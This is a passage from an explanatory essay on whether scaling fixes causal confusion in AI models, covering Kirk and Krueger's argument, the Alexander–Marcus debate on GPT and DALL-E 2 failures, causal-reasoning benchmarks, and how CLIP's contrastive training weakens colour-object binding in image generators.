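If both towns were equally likely beforehand, the model should now predict almost 0.77. It could learn this by ordinary empirical risk minimisation if its training data kept each town's records together. Language models read long passages, and the context can serve much the same purpose as the missing labels. So Kirk and Krueger's claim that such training can "never" avoid confusion is too strong as a claim about prediction, although the ten records still don't show what would happen if someone handed out shorts.

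Another objection was that fitting a huge dataset requires compressing it, and spurious correlations are shallow patterns that help compress it only a little. The objector expected that as models grow, their confusions would cancel out and the true causal structure would remain, because it explains the most data with the shortest description. Another commenter expected a model to learn both the causal structure and the spurious patterns, and to remain uncertain about which was which, as people do.

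The post had already discussed a similar idea, which it called speculative but did not dismiss. The objection seems sound if the weather shows up in the data, even indirectly. If it never does, a direct link between shorts and ice cream may be the shortest description of the data. Even a model that learns both patterns still has to use the right one when it acts.

The remaining objection was that a model might fail at first in a new setting, but fine-tuning would let it learn from its failures and clear up the confusion. The paper argued that further training with the same objective would only teach the model the new setting's spurious correlations, so it would do well there until conditions changed again. The paper suggested that training in which the model acts and learns from the results would be better, but left open whether this would be enough.

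One reader cited experiments suggesting that a network may already have learned the right features without using them, so that retraining only its last layer is enough. If that holds for large models, the problem could be fixed with little compute. Kirk and Krueger noted that a model that suddenly lost its confusion during fine-tuning would probably show a leap in ability, which would prove wrong any forecasters who had taken the confusion for a lasting limit.

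### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence that scale helps comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate people playing 3D games, using more than 8,300 hours of recorded play. Players tend to hold a key down for many frames, so a network can predict the next action quite well by copying the last one and ignoring the screen. This is the brake-light problem again. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks made the networks rely more on real causes, at least for some types of causal reasoning. Yue and colleagues found a similar trend in game-playing networks of up to 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They suggest that larger networks and more data may be a practical solution.

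This is good evidence against the idea that training on recordings always leaves a network confused. But the real causes of the players' actions were visible on the screen, so the experiment resembles the stop sign more than the shorts. Besides scale, a separate component for producing actions also reduced the copying. And under 1% of the data came from people who took over when an earlier version of the network got stuck, so the data were not entirely passive.

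Hidden causes are harder to deal with. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Atari games in which the learner sees only part of the screen, such as the left half of a boxing ring, while it learns from a demonstrator's play. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. A standard algorithm of this kind, redesigned to cope with hidden causes, learned to place the ball in the corners in Pong, where the programmed opponent could not return it. Atari games are very different from large language models, but the work shows that researchers have methods aimed at this problem that don't involve making the network bigger.

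*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fine-tuning language models to answer questions about causal graphs, which are diagrams that show what causes what. One taught models from example answers, and the other, reinforcement learning, rewarded them for answers that a program could verify. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over better to new questions, but only for certain combinations of model size and training question, and only if the model was already fairly competent. The skills that improved included marginalisation, which means averaging over the possible values of a variable, as in the ice cream calculation. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve some of the relevant skills, but calculating correctly from a causal graph is easier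 than noticing that an important cause is missing from the data.

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered it still unclear whether language models can be trusted with causal inference from statistics. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Kirk and Krueger's concern. They had 30 language models design drones, and the models could use up to 200 drones for experiments before submitting a final design. In one family of games, bad weather often destroys the antenna, but a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone. The models see only the drones that return, most of which have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna is a mistake, although the damage makes it look like a sensible fix.

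The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%. More computing power for reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8%, compared with 67.8% and 65.4% at its two settings with more reasoning. When Chen and colleagues removed the bias in which drones the models saw, the average for models that could experiment rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

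The models' written explanations were worse than their designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The graders were other language models, which agreed only moderately on these criteria, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the designs also suggest poor causal reasoning. In about one in ten of the antenna sessions, a model tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 70% survival with the weak antenna before it went back to a strong one.

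These results are evidence that reading about causality, followed by the usual fine-tuning, is not enough to make a model handle hidden causes reliably. The models could act and still mostly failed to find the mechanism. But the results don't show that training on fixed data caused these failures. The misleading correlations were in the game's records, not in the models' training data, and a person who had never heard of survivorship bias might also strengthen the antenna.

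## The case that the failure says nothing about future systems

The commenter under Kirk and Krueger's post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* dismissed the stop-sign example because of a detailed diagnosis of CLIP. Scott Alexander also expected errors of this kind to be weak evidence about later systems, but he had no such diagnosis. He reasoned that newer models usually got right what older ones had got wrong, and he expected that to continue. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

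### What CLIP never had to learn

OpenAI used contrastive training to teach CLIP to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of hundreds of numbers. Training pushes the lists for a matching pair closer together and the lists for a mismatched pair further apart.

Suppose the network compares a picture with many captions, only one of which is true, and gives caption j the similarity score sⱼ. The loss for that picture is

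−log [exp(s_true) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)]

The fraction is the true caption's share of the total. When every other caption scores much lower, the share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

The commenter pointed out that the wrong captions are almost always wildly wrong. A picture of a green stop sign among red flowers might compete with "a drawing of a great white shark", but rarely with a caption that swaps the two colours. A network that detects a stop sign and flowers will pick the right caption nearly every time, and identifying which is green improves its accuracy very little. The commenter guessed that when CLIP was given a picture and caption as close as the prompt and the worst of the red signs, they belonged together 99.9% of the time.

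DALL-E 2 started from CLIP's numbers, so on this account it inherited the weakness.

The formula also shows why the proposed repair might work. Suppose a developer adds the colour-swapped caption to the wrong captions, and the network gives it the same score as the true one. Then the true caption's share can't exceed one half, and the loss for that picture can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, until the network learns to score the true caption higher. Researchers call wrong captions that closely resemble the true one hard negatives. The commenter thought it would be "incredibly easy" to include more of them and expected the failure to disappear immediately.

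One reader replied only that this wasn't true, and another declined to respond because of possible "info-hazards", meaning information that could be dangerous to spread.

The commenter's conclusion can be no more certain than the diagnosis, which the next section examines. Even if the diagnosis is right, a network trained on swapped colours learns about colours. It would probably need other near-miss examples to learn who is riding whom or how many cubes there are, and someone has to notice each gap before filling it. The commenter's account of CLIP also sounds rather like Kirk and Krueger's general complaint, because it describes CLIP lowering its average error with a shortcut that worked on its training data but failed on an unusual request.

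But developers can repair this shortcut by choosing different captions, because the pictures contain the missing information, whereas in the ice cream example nobody recorded the weather. And the commenter was talking about the most that present techniques can achieve, which a fault doesn't reduce if people already know how to fix it.

### Alexander's record of repairs

Alexander had come to the subject by trying to get DALL-E 2 to design a set of stained glass windows about the virtues of rationality, which he described in *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* (2022). One window was to show the astronomer Tycho Brahe with his pet moose, but Brahe came out looking a bit like Santa Claus. When Alexander changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe also got a red and white cap. Another window needed a raven with a key in its mouth, but none of the pictures included a key.

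He concluded that every object in a scene influences everything else in it. Still, he refused to call the problems inherent to AI art. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them and letting the program look at other pictures would solve the rest. He expected the problems to go away "with a few months of future research".

When readers asked why he was so confident, Alexander pointed to the history of OpenAI's language models. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, completed absurdly. Alexander gave nine of them to the newest version of GPT-3. One prompt added a trophy to two already on a table, and GPT-2 had given the total as five, while the newer model gave three. GPT-2 had also given Creole as the language of someone who grew up on Mykonos, and the newer model gave Greek. But the newer model still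 gave the wrong location for keys left in a pub, and its answer to another prompt left a third of a litre in a broken bottle after all the water had come out. Alexander scored it at between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly the answers were judged.

In one of the doubtful cases, GPT-3 wrote that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, "speaks fluent Spanish". Alexander defended the answer because Americans don't usually tell one another in English that they are fluent in English. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. His defence was reasonable, since GPT-3 was trained to continue texts and nothing in the prompt marked this one as a logic puzzle. But retesting a model by rewording only the prompts it failed can only improve its results.

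Alexander then tried six prompts from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis's August 2020 article about the original GPT-3. In one of them, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The 2020 model had suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, while the newer one suggested removing the table's legs. Alexander counted four clear successes. He gave half a point for a prompt about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, because the model wrote that this was a bad idea but that the lawyer might persuade the court to accept it. He gave nothing for a story about buying a boy called Jack a top, which the model continued by writing that Jack would like a bottom.

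A larger retest found less improvement. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 of their prompts, including the ones that the old model had got right. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%. They agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes. But it also did worse on some prompts. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three others join, the old model correctly answered seven and the new one answered five.

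Chance may explain part of the difference between these results. GPT-3's answers are partly random, so a second try at a failed prompt will sometimes succeed even if the model hasn't improved. A model that was right half the time would have about a 34% chance (22/64) of getting at least four of six prompts right. Prompts that the old model had failed are presumably harder than average, so four successes are somewhat more impressive, but six prompts are too few to show much either way. Marcus suggested that Alexander's result might have been a fluke.

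The next model's result was harder to attribute to luck. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post after being told to keep its answers short. A model with a 75% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all 15 right only about once in 75 attempts.

| Prompts | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
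| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 5 to 7 right |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 4.5 right |
| 80 from 2020, passed and failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 40 right, 8 flawed, 32 wrong |
| The same 15 that Alexander used | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 right |

All of this evidence concerns text, so Alexander had to assume that image generators would improve in the same way. That was plausible if he was right that DALL-E 2's main problem was how poorly it processed language. He also said that his examples did not prove Marcus wrong, because a program can stop making a particular mistake without becoming intelligent. ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, will greet a user again if the user types "Hello" in the middle of a conversation. A programmer could fix that within a year, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander claimed that if GPT models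 lack some essential quality, the failures Marcus had listed were not evidence of it, because they kept disappearing in the next model.

### Memorised or patched answers

The main objection to this record, which Marcus raised in 2022, is that the published prompts may have ended up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. After GPT-4's release, he complained that nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures without knowing what was in its training data.

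Alexander anticipated the objection and also tried a conceptually similar prompt for each of the originals, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's example by hand. He reported that it hadn't. This is the right kind of check, but he didn't list the substitutes, so readers can't judge how similar they were. The forum user who tested GPT-4 did the same with a couple of the prompts and found the model performed just as well.

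An accusation that OpenAI was directly patching GPT-3's errors had already been discredited that spring. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), the AI critic Gary Smith retried some questions that GPT-3 had answered badly in January and found that it now answered them sensibly. He also tried two of Marcus and Davis's prompts, including the one about the dining table, with similar results. Some answers seemed to improve overnight. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train a version of GPT-3, and he concluded that they were correcting its answers by hand.

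But one reader asked GPT-3 several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, one of the questions whose answers OpenAI had supposedly corrected. The answers varied, and according to one, a bat could be used. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the company hired people to edit answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken.

Seeing a published failure also doesn't obviously help a model. A reader of the GPT-4 retest pointed out that the web pages with Marcus's prompts contain GPT-3's bad answers and mostly don't supply better ones. A model that merely copied its training data should therefore repeat the mistakes. To do better, a model would have to learn that an answer is wrong from the mockery around it, an ability that critics of language models usually don't credit them with. The same reasoning applies to pictures, since the people who published DALL-E 2's failures usually showed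 the wrong pictures next to the prompts. Developers could still have deliberately added correct examples to the training data, and only someone with access to that data could rule this out.

Marcus restated the objection more fully in 2025, after Alexander had declared victory in his bet with Vitor. He wrote that a developer could create extra training data for any known problem, and he criticised Alexander for not considering this. He had found that ChatGPT's image generator succeeded on prompts that people had already discussed and did less well on new ones. However, his main new prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. This was harder than the old prompts, so the added difficulty, rather than memorisation, could explain the difference.

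Marcus also cited the psychologist John R. Anderson, who argued that many different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so a small sample is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it. Marcus used this argument against the successes Alexander cited, but it also applies to the failures Marcus cited.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

Alexander's expectations rested on a wider view of understanding. In 2025 he wrote that a model moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He thought this account wasn't quite right, because people still had a kind of mental agency that AI largely lacked, but he considered even that a large difference in degree, not in kind.

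Marcus thinks that GPT models lack a specific ability to model the world. In his second reply to Marcus, in June 2022, Alexander wrote that he suspected people have no separate ability of this kind either. On his account, a brain begins by predicting simple patterns and builds more abstract ones from them, some of which eventually come to resemble logic. He pointed out that when one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its function, which suggests that the parts don't differ much in basic design. He also doubted that the five million years or so since humans and chimpanzees separated were long enough for a fundamentally new kind of brain to evolve, though they were long enough for the old one to grow larger.

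Some of Alexander's evidence was about people who reason badly. The Soviet psychologist Luria told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When he asked what colour the bears there were, one peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander took such answers to show that formal reasoning is a skill people build from weaker abilities. But the peasant added that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear, so he may have been able to reason but unwilling to trust a stranger's premises.

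Alexander was not very sure of his view, and he was much more cautious than the commenter who claimed that we can learn nothing from the stop signs. He said he was close to 50–50 on his theory of the brain. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, but only a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without another basic change in approach.

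Recent research gives some support to the idea that pattern matching can achieve a lot. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the meaningful words in texts with nonsense and found that language models could often recover the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The model can't have looked up the nonsense words, so it must have relied on the structure that remained. This is evidence against the view that language models ignore how words fit together, but it doesn't show that an image generator can draw what a sentence describes.

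Alexander admitted that one fact fitted his view poorly. In 2025 he asked ChatGPT for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The picture was not quite right, whereas a smart person can follow a prompt of any length. He suggested that the program was like someone who hears a long request once and has to remember it. He conceded that he couldn't prove this, and that the comparison was not obvious because the program has access to the prompt throughout. He thought a program that drew one part, checked the prompt and then drew the next might solve the problem.

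If his explanation is right, success rates should fall gradually as prompts get longer, and each new generation of models should handle longer prompts. A short prompt that kept failing because it described an unfamiliar relation would be better evidence for a difference in kind.

### What each version predicts

The commenter's argument implies that a changed training objective would fix the colours in a generator of the same size. A much bigger CLIP trained with the old objective should still confuse them, because it would still almost never have to distinguish captions that differ only in which object has which colour. Alexander, however, predicted that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and that it would solve all these problems. If only a new objective helped, the errors would have been temporary, as he expected, but not for the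 reason he gave.

Alexander's text examples don't show that the improvement came from size. He described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but his answer to the bathing-suit prompt was almost identical to the one Davis and Marcus got from a model they identified as text-davinci-002. Marcus described this model as a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with the contractors' help. Fine-tuning normally leaves a network the same size, so the improvement from the 2020 model probably owed little to size. Alexander's earlier forecast of "a few months of future research" was less specific, and either a new training method or a larger network would fulfil it.

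The blogger Gwern combined the two arguments in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. He blamed the CLIP stage for DALL-E 2's muddled scenes and thought that an existing language model would make a much better text encoder. He also thought that developers could eventually make generators large enough not to need the CLIP stage. In his view, known techniques could solve all of DALL-E 2's problems, including its terrible spelling. In a note added in 2026, he reported that several generators could by then put large amounts of accurate text into pictures.

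The philosopher Raphaël Millière took a more cautious position in May 2022, the day after Google released Imagen. He agreed with much of what the commenter would write a month later. CLIP needed only enough features to match a picture with its caption, so it probably lost the information needed for counting, relative position and what he called variable binding, which includes attribute binding. The diffusion model could not restore that information. But Imagen's text encoder was T5-XXL, a language model much larger than CLIP and trained on much more text, and Google had found that enlarging the encoder improved the pictures. To Millière, Imagen seemed better than DALL-E 2 at spelling, counting, relative position and some forms of binding.

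This comparison fits both predictions, because Google had changed the encoder's training task as well as its size. Millière did not think the problem was solved. Google had asked people to compare the two generators on 200 prompts, some of which came from Marcus and his colleagues. The judges rated Imagen slightly below DALL-E 2 on those complex prompts.

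## Why early generators gave objects the wrong colours

OpenAI's researchers suspected CLIP before anyone complained about red stop signs. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) introduced DALL-E 2 and acknowledged that it was worse at matching attributes to objects than a similar OpenAI model that didn't generate images from CLIP's numbers. They guessed that this was because the numbers do not explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object. Two months later, the commenter gave much the same diagnosis but also explained how CLIP's training could have caused the problem. Later experiments support most of this diagnosis but also point to causes of wrong colours that a better CLIP would not remove.

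### What CLIP's training rewards

The previous section gave CLIP's loss for a single picture. In practice developers train on batches of N pictures and their N captions, and the network scores every picture with every caption. The score is the cosine similarity of their two lists of numbers, multiplied by a scaling factor. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If sⱼₖ is the score of picture j with caption k, the loss for the batch is

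−(1/2N) · Σⱼ { ln [exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ)] + ln [exp(sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ)] }

The first logarithm measures how well the network picks the right caption for picture j, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for caption j.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs includes a green stop sign among red flowers, and each of the other 999 captions scores 15 below the true one. The loss for choosing this picture's caption is then

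ln(1 + 999 · e⁻¹⁵) ≈ 0.0003

The caption "a red stop sign in a field of green flowers" does not appear in this sum. The network could give it the same score as the true caption, and the loss would still be 0.0003. So this batch does not directly train the network to tell the two apart.

A batch would very rarely contain the swapped caption by chance. If one caption in ten million were a near miss of this kind, about 0.3% of batches of 30,000 would include one. Collecting more data of the same sort wouldn't change that percentage.

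With so little pressure to learn which thing is which colour, the network may settle for what researchers call a bag of words, an encoding that keeps the words but loses their arrangement. In the simplest version, the numbers for a caption are just the sum of the numbers for its words:

v(green) + v(cube) + v(red) + v(sphere)

Addition ignores order, so "a green cube and a red sphere" and "a red cube and a green sphere" get identical numbers.

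Now add the swapped caption to the batch as a hard negative, and let d be the gap between its score and that of the true caption. The loss for choosing the caption is then at least

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

because the other captions can only add to it. At d = 0 this is the 0.69 of the previous section, more than 2,000 times the loss without the hard negative. At d = 1 it is 0.31, and at d = 3 only 0.05. The pressure to widen the gap, which is the slope of this curve, falls from 0.5 at d = 0 to about 0.05 at d = 3. One hard negative therefore gives the network a strong reason to start distinguishing the captions, but little reason to separate them widely. If the scaling factor is 100, a gap of 3 is a difference of only 0.03 in cosine similarity. A generator that draws from these numbers might still miss such a small difference.

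Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether matching pictures with captions requires word order. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photograph collections, and most of the models they tried, including CLIP, matched pictures and captions almost as well as before. Cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling those also made little difference. They concluded that a model can do well on this kind of task by taking a shortcut and ignoring arrangement. CLIP could therefore have taken this shortcut, but tests of binding are needed to show whether it did.

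### Tests of CLIP's binding

In one such test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed models photographs of two objects and asked them to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 cases, when guessing would give 50%. BLIP, which also uses a contrastive loss, got 88%, so contrastive training does not by itself prevent a model from learning to bind. BLIP's developers had made some of its training examples harder by selecting pairs that closely resembled each other, which is roughly what the commenter recommended. However, BLIP did badly on many questions about who does what to whom. Given a picture of a horse eating grass, it chose "the grass is eating the horse" with 81% probability.

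Tests that use photographs can make a model look better at binding than it is. One of the captions is often implausible, such as one that describes a crouching door, so the model can sometimes choose correctly without relying much on the picture. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) avoided this by using computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders, which have no usual colour or size. It compared CLIP with Imagen and with Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable generator from 2022.

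Each task had 1,000 examples and two possible captions. CLIP picks the caption with the higher score. To get a choice from the generator, a diffusion model, Clark and Jaini added noise to the picture and had the model remove it, once with each caption. The caption that led to the smaller error counted as the model's answer.

| What the captions differ in | CLIP | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
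| A colour that is or isn't in the picture | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| A shape that is or isn't in the picture | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Which shape has which colour | 54% | 85% | 100% |
| Which shape has which size | 52% | 63% | 99% |
| Which colour is in which position | 49% | 53% | 72% |

CLIP recognised the colours and shapes but matched them no better than chance, as one would expect if its training rewarded recognising them but not matching them. The models differed in size, training data and input resolution, so the experiment can't show that the contrastive loss alone caused the difference.

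Stable Diffusion's 85% suggests that CLIP's text encoder preserves the connection between shapes and colours, because Stable Diffusion uses that encoder and could not have recovered the connection from the caption if the encoder had lost it. CLIP and Stable Diffusion probably differ because they use different parts of the encoder's output. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each word and a summary of the whole caption. CLIP compares only the summary with the picture, while Stable Diffusion gives the lists for all the words to its drawing network. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) similarly reports in its title that CLIP ignores arrangement when it compares text with pictures, but not when it deals with text alone or pictures alone.

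The generators were also much worse when a caption described only one of the two objects, as when they had to choose between "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere" for a picture that also contained a cube. On the two such tasks that paired colours with shapes, Imagen scored 66% and 73%, and Stable Diffusion 65% and 59%. Clark and Jaini noticed that Imagen often chose the caption with the larger object's colour, even when the caption gave that colour to the wrong shape. They suggested that knowing the colour of a large area helps a diffusion model remove heavy noise, whatever the object is. If so, training a generator to remove noise can teach it a different shortcut from CLIP's.

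### How CLIP affected DALL-E 2's pictures

The commenter's guess that CLIP would be 99.9% sure of a match suggests that DALL-E 2 draws a picture and CLIP approves it. Some earlier generators did work rather like this, using a method called CLIP guidance, which adjusts the unfinished picture at each step to raise its CLIP score. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP guidance with the method described in the first section, which strengthens the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. Human judges preferred the latter, both for realism and for how well the picture fitted its caption.

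DALL-E 2 does not ask CLIP to approve the finished picture. It works in two stages:

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

Here y is the caption, z is CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, and x is the picture itself. Ramesh and colleagues call the network that produces z the prior and the diffusion model that draws x the decoder. CLIP's score plays a small part in the first stage, because the prior produces two candidates for z and the program keeps the one that scores higher with the caption. But this happens before the decoder draws anything, and if CLIP gives a scene with swapped colours the same score as the right one, the score won't help choose between them.

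The colours can go wrong in either stage. The prior might produce numbers for the wrong scene, or numbers for the right scene that don't make clear which object is which colour. Ramesh and colleagues looked for the second problem without using a prompt. They gave CLIP pictures of two differently coloured objects and had the decoder redraw each picture from CLIP's numbers alone. In two examples, the decoder mixed up the objects' colours, and in a third it got their relative sizes wrong.

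There was no sentence to misread, so the mix-ups are good evidence that the link between object and colour can be lost when CLIP turns a picture into numbers. However, the numbers may have contained the link and the decoder failed to use it. Ramesh and colleagues also chose difficult examples and did not report how often the mix-ups happened.

Their comparison with GLIDE, the generator that Nichol and colleagues had developed, supports the same conclusion. DALL-E 2's decoder is a modified GLIDE, so the main difference between the systems is that GLIDE draws directly from the caption. DALL-E 2 struggled more than GLIDE with "a red cube on top of a blue cube", though the evidence is again a set of pictures rather than a success rate. On ordinary captions, human judges thought DALL-E 2's pictures fitted better than GLIDE's in 45.3% of comparisons and found them more varied in 70.5%. OpenAI had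 therefore accepted slightly less accurate pictures in exchange for more variety, and the loss of accuracy seems to have been larger than usual for prompts that required binding.

Ramesh and colleagues had also tried to prevent the problem. They kept GLIDE's direct route from the words to the decoder, hoping the decoder would learn aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as binding. This helped little, and they didn't say why. A plausible reason is that in training, the decoder usually had CLIP's numbers for the picture it was restoring. Those numbers already contained most of the information in a caption, and the caption was missing half the time, so the decoder could improve little by learning to use the caption closely.

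A user also couldn't correct the colours by making the decoder follow the prompt more strongly. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with "a green vase filled with red roses", the lighting and shadows improved but the content stayed the same, because CLIP's numbers had already determined it. If the prior had produced numbers for a red stop sign, stronger guidance in the decoder would probably have produced a more realistic red stop sign.

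### Wrong colours in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion has no such intermediate stage, and it still gets colours wrong. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, gave it 500 prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana" and had people check the pictures. Missing objects were a more common problem than wrong colours, and only 34.5% of the pictures contained both objects. Both objects had the right colours in 19.2% of all the pictures, or 56% of those that contained both (19.2/34.5).

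Part of the problem is that CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the numbers for each word can include information from earlier words but not from later ones. Feng and colleagues noticed that a prompt for a yellow apple and red bananas tended to produce yellow bananas. To find out why, they encoded "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple", then replaced the numbers for the short prompt with the numbers for the same words in the longer one. Starting from the same noise, Stable Diffusion now drew an apple with a large, unnatural green area. The numbers for "red" had picked up information about the green bag, though this is only one example.

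But this mechanism can't explain the red stop signs. In "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", the word "red" comes after "stop sign", so the numbers for "stop sign" can't be affected by it. If anything, the flowers should turn green. The red must have come from somewhere else, such as the usual colour of stop signs or a summary of the whole prompt, which DALL-E 2 depends on heavily.

In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) looked for the same contamination in 780 prompts such as "a green bench and a red car". In the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, the word for the second object drew more on the first colour than on its own in about 66% of cases, compared with 1.5% for LLaMA 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. When they adjusted CLIP by hand to weaken these wrong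 connections, the colour score rose by only about 3%. They concluded that the contamination was a minor cause of the colour errors.

They then tested how well Stable Diffusion could draw with better numbers. They froze the drawing network and adjusted the numbers for each prompt until those numbers worked well with a set of good pictures of that scene. The average colour score, from the same question-answering test that Huang and colleagues use, rose from 0.36 to 0.75 out of 1. Texture rose from 0.43 to 0.73 and shape from 0.36 to 0.59. The drawing network could therefore produce many scenes that it normally got wrong. The text encoder may not have been the only cause of the errors, though, because numbers tuned to pictures of a scene can contain much more than any encoder could get from the sentence.

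A simpler correction says more about what CLIP's text encoder retains. Zarei and colleagues trained a single linear formula that they applied to the numbers c for each word in every prompt:

c′ = Wᵀc + b

This can stretch or rotate the numbers, but it can't separate two identical encodings. It still raised the colour score from 0.38 to 0.48, which suggests that the encoder's output contained useful information that the drawing network wasn't using well. A version that also took in the neighbouring words reached 0.54, probably because an adjective usually stands next to its noun. Some of the gain may have come from drawing objects that had previously been left out rather than from better binding, since the score falls when an object is absent. Zarei and colleagues had used the same score to choose their training pictures, which could have inflated the results. But people who compared pictures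 made with and without the second correction preferred the corrected ones 52% of the time and the originals 35%.

CLIP's text encoder seems to be only part of the problem. Clark and Jaini cite a finding by Imagen's developers that using CLIP's encoder instead of T5 made Imagen worse at specific colours and positions. This is stronger evidence against CLIP than most comparisons, because the rest of the generator stayed the same. But using T5 is not enough to prevent colour errors. DeepFloyd IF, an open generator built on Imagen's design, also uses T5. In Zarei and colleagues' tests it scored 0.60 for colour, but a version with a smaller drawing network scored only 0.44, not far above Stable Diffusion's 0.38. Both versions used the same type of text encoder, so the drawing network evidently matters too.

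Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, had people check pictures made from Feng and colleagues' prompts for attribute leakage, where one object takes on at least some of the other's colour. They found it in 64.9% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 73.0% of DeepFloyd IF's. DeepFloyd IF still got both objects and colours right more often, in 35.6% of pictures compared with Stable Diffusion's 20.7%. Its leakage may be higher partly because it drew more of the objects, and a colour can't leak onto an object that isn't there. But its much better text encoder did not stop leakage.

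Trusca and colleagues also tested SynGen, a method that steers the drawing process so that each colour word affects the same part of the picture as its noun. SynGen kept CLIP's text encoder, but its leakage rate was 32.1%, about half of Stable Diffusion's. Much of Stable Diffusion's leakage must therefore have come from how the drawing network used the words.

### Separating binding from usual colours

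None of this shows how much weak binding and prior override each contributed to the red stop sign. A simple experiment could separate them by varying whether the prompt names one object or two, and whether it asks for a colour that conflicts with an object's usual colour.

| | No conflict with a usual colour | Conflict with a usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "A green cube" (baseline) | "A green stop sign" (prior override alone) |
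| Two objects | "A green cube and a red sphere" (binding alone) | "A green stop sign in a field of red flowers" (both) |

The prompt "a green stop sign" names only one object and one colour, so if a generator drew a red sign, it could not have swapped colours between objects. The error would have to come from stop signs usually being red.

The four success rates would also show whether the difficulties make each other worse. Suppose a generator succeeds 95% of the time with the green cube, 70% with the green stop sign alone, and 50% with the cube and sphere. If the two difficulties were independent, the expected success rate for the full prompt would be

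0.95 · (0.70/0.95) · (0.50/0.95) ≈ 0.37

A much lower rate would mean that the combination is harder than its parts. These rates are invented, but they show how little we can conclude from ten pictures. A generator with a true rate of 37% would draw two or fewer green signs in ten attempts about 22% of the time, so Kirk and Krueger's result of at most two would not be surprising.

The success rates reported above come from scenes with at least two objects, so they do not measure how often a generator would draw a lone stop sign in the wrong colour. But one of Trusca and colleagues' examples shows how usual colours and weak binding can combine to cause errors. They asked several generators for "yellow grass and silver fence", and all did well. When they asked for "silver grass and yellow fence", only the versions they had modified to improve binding succeeded.

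The two prompts contain the same words, as with the astronaut and the horse. A generator that ignored word order could still get the usual version right by defaulting to yellow grass, which is more common than silver grass.

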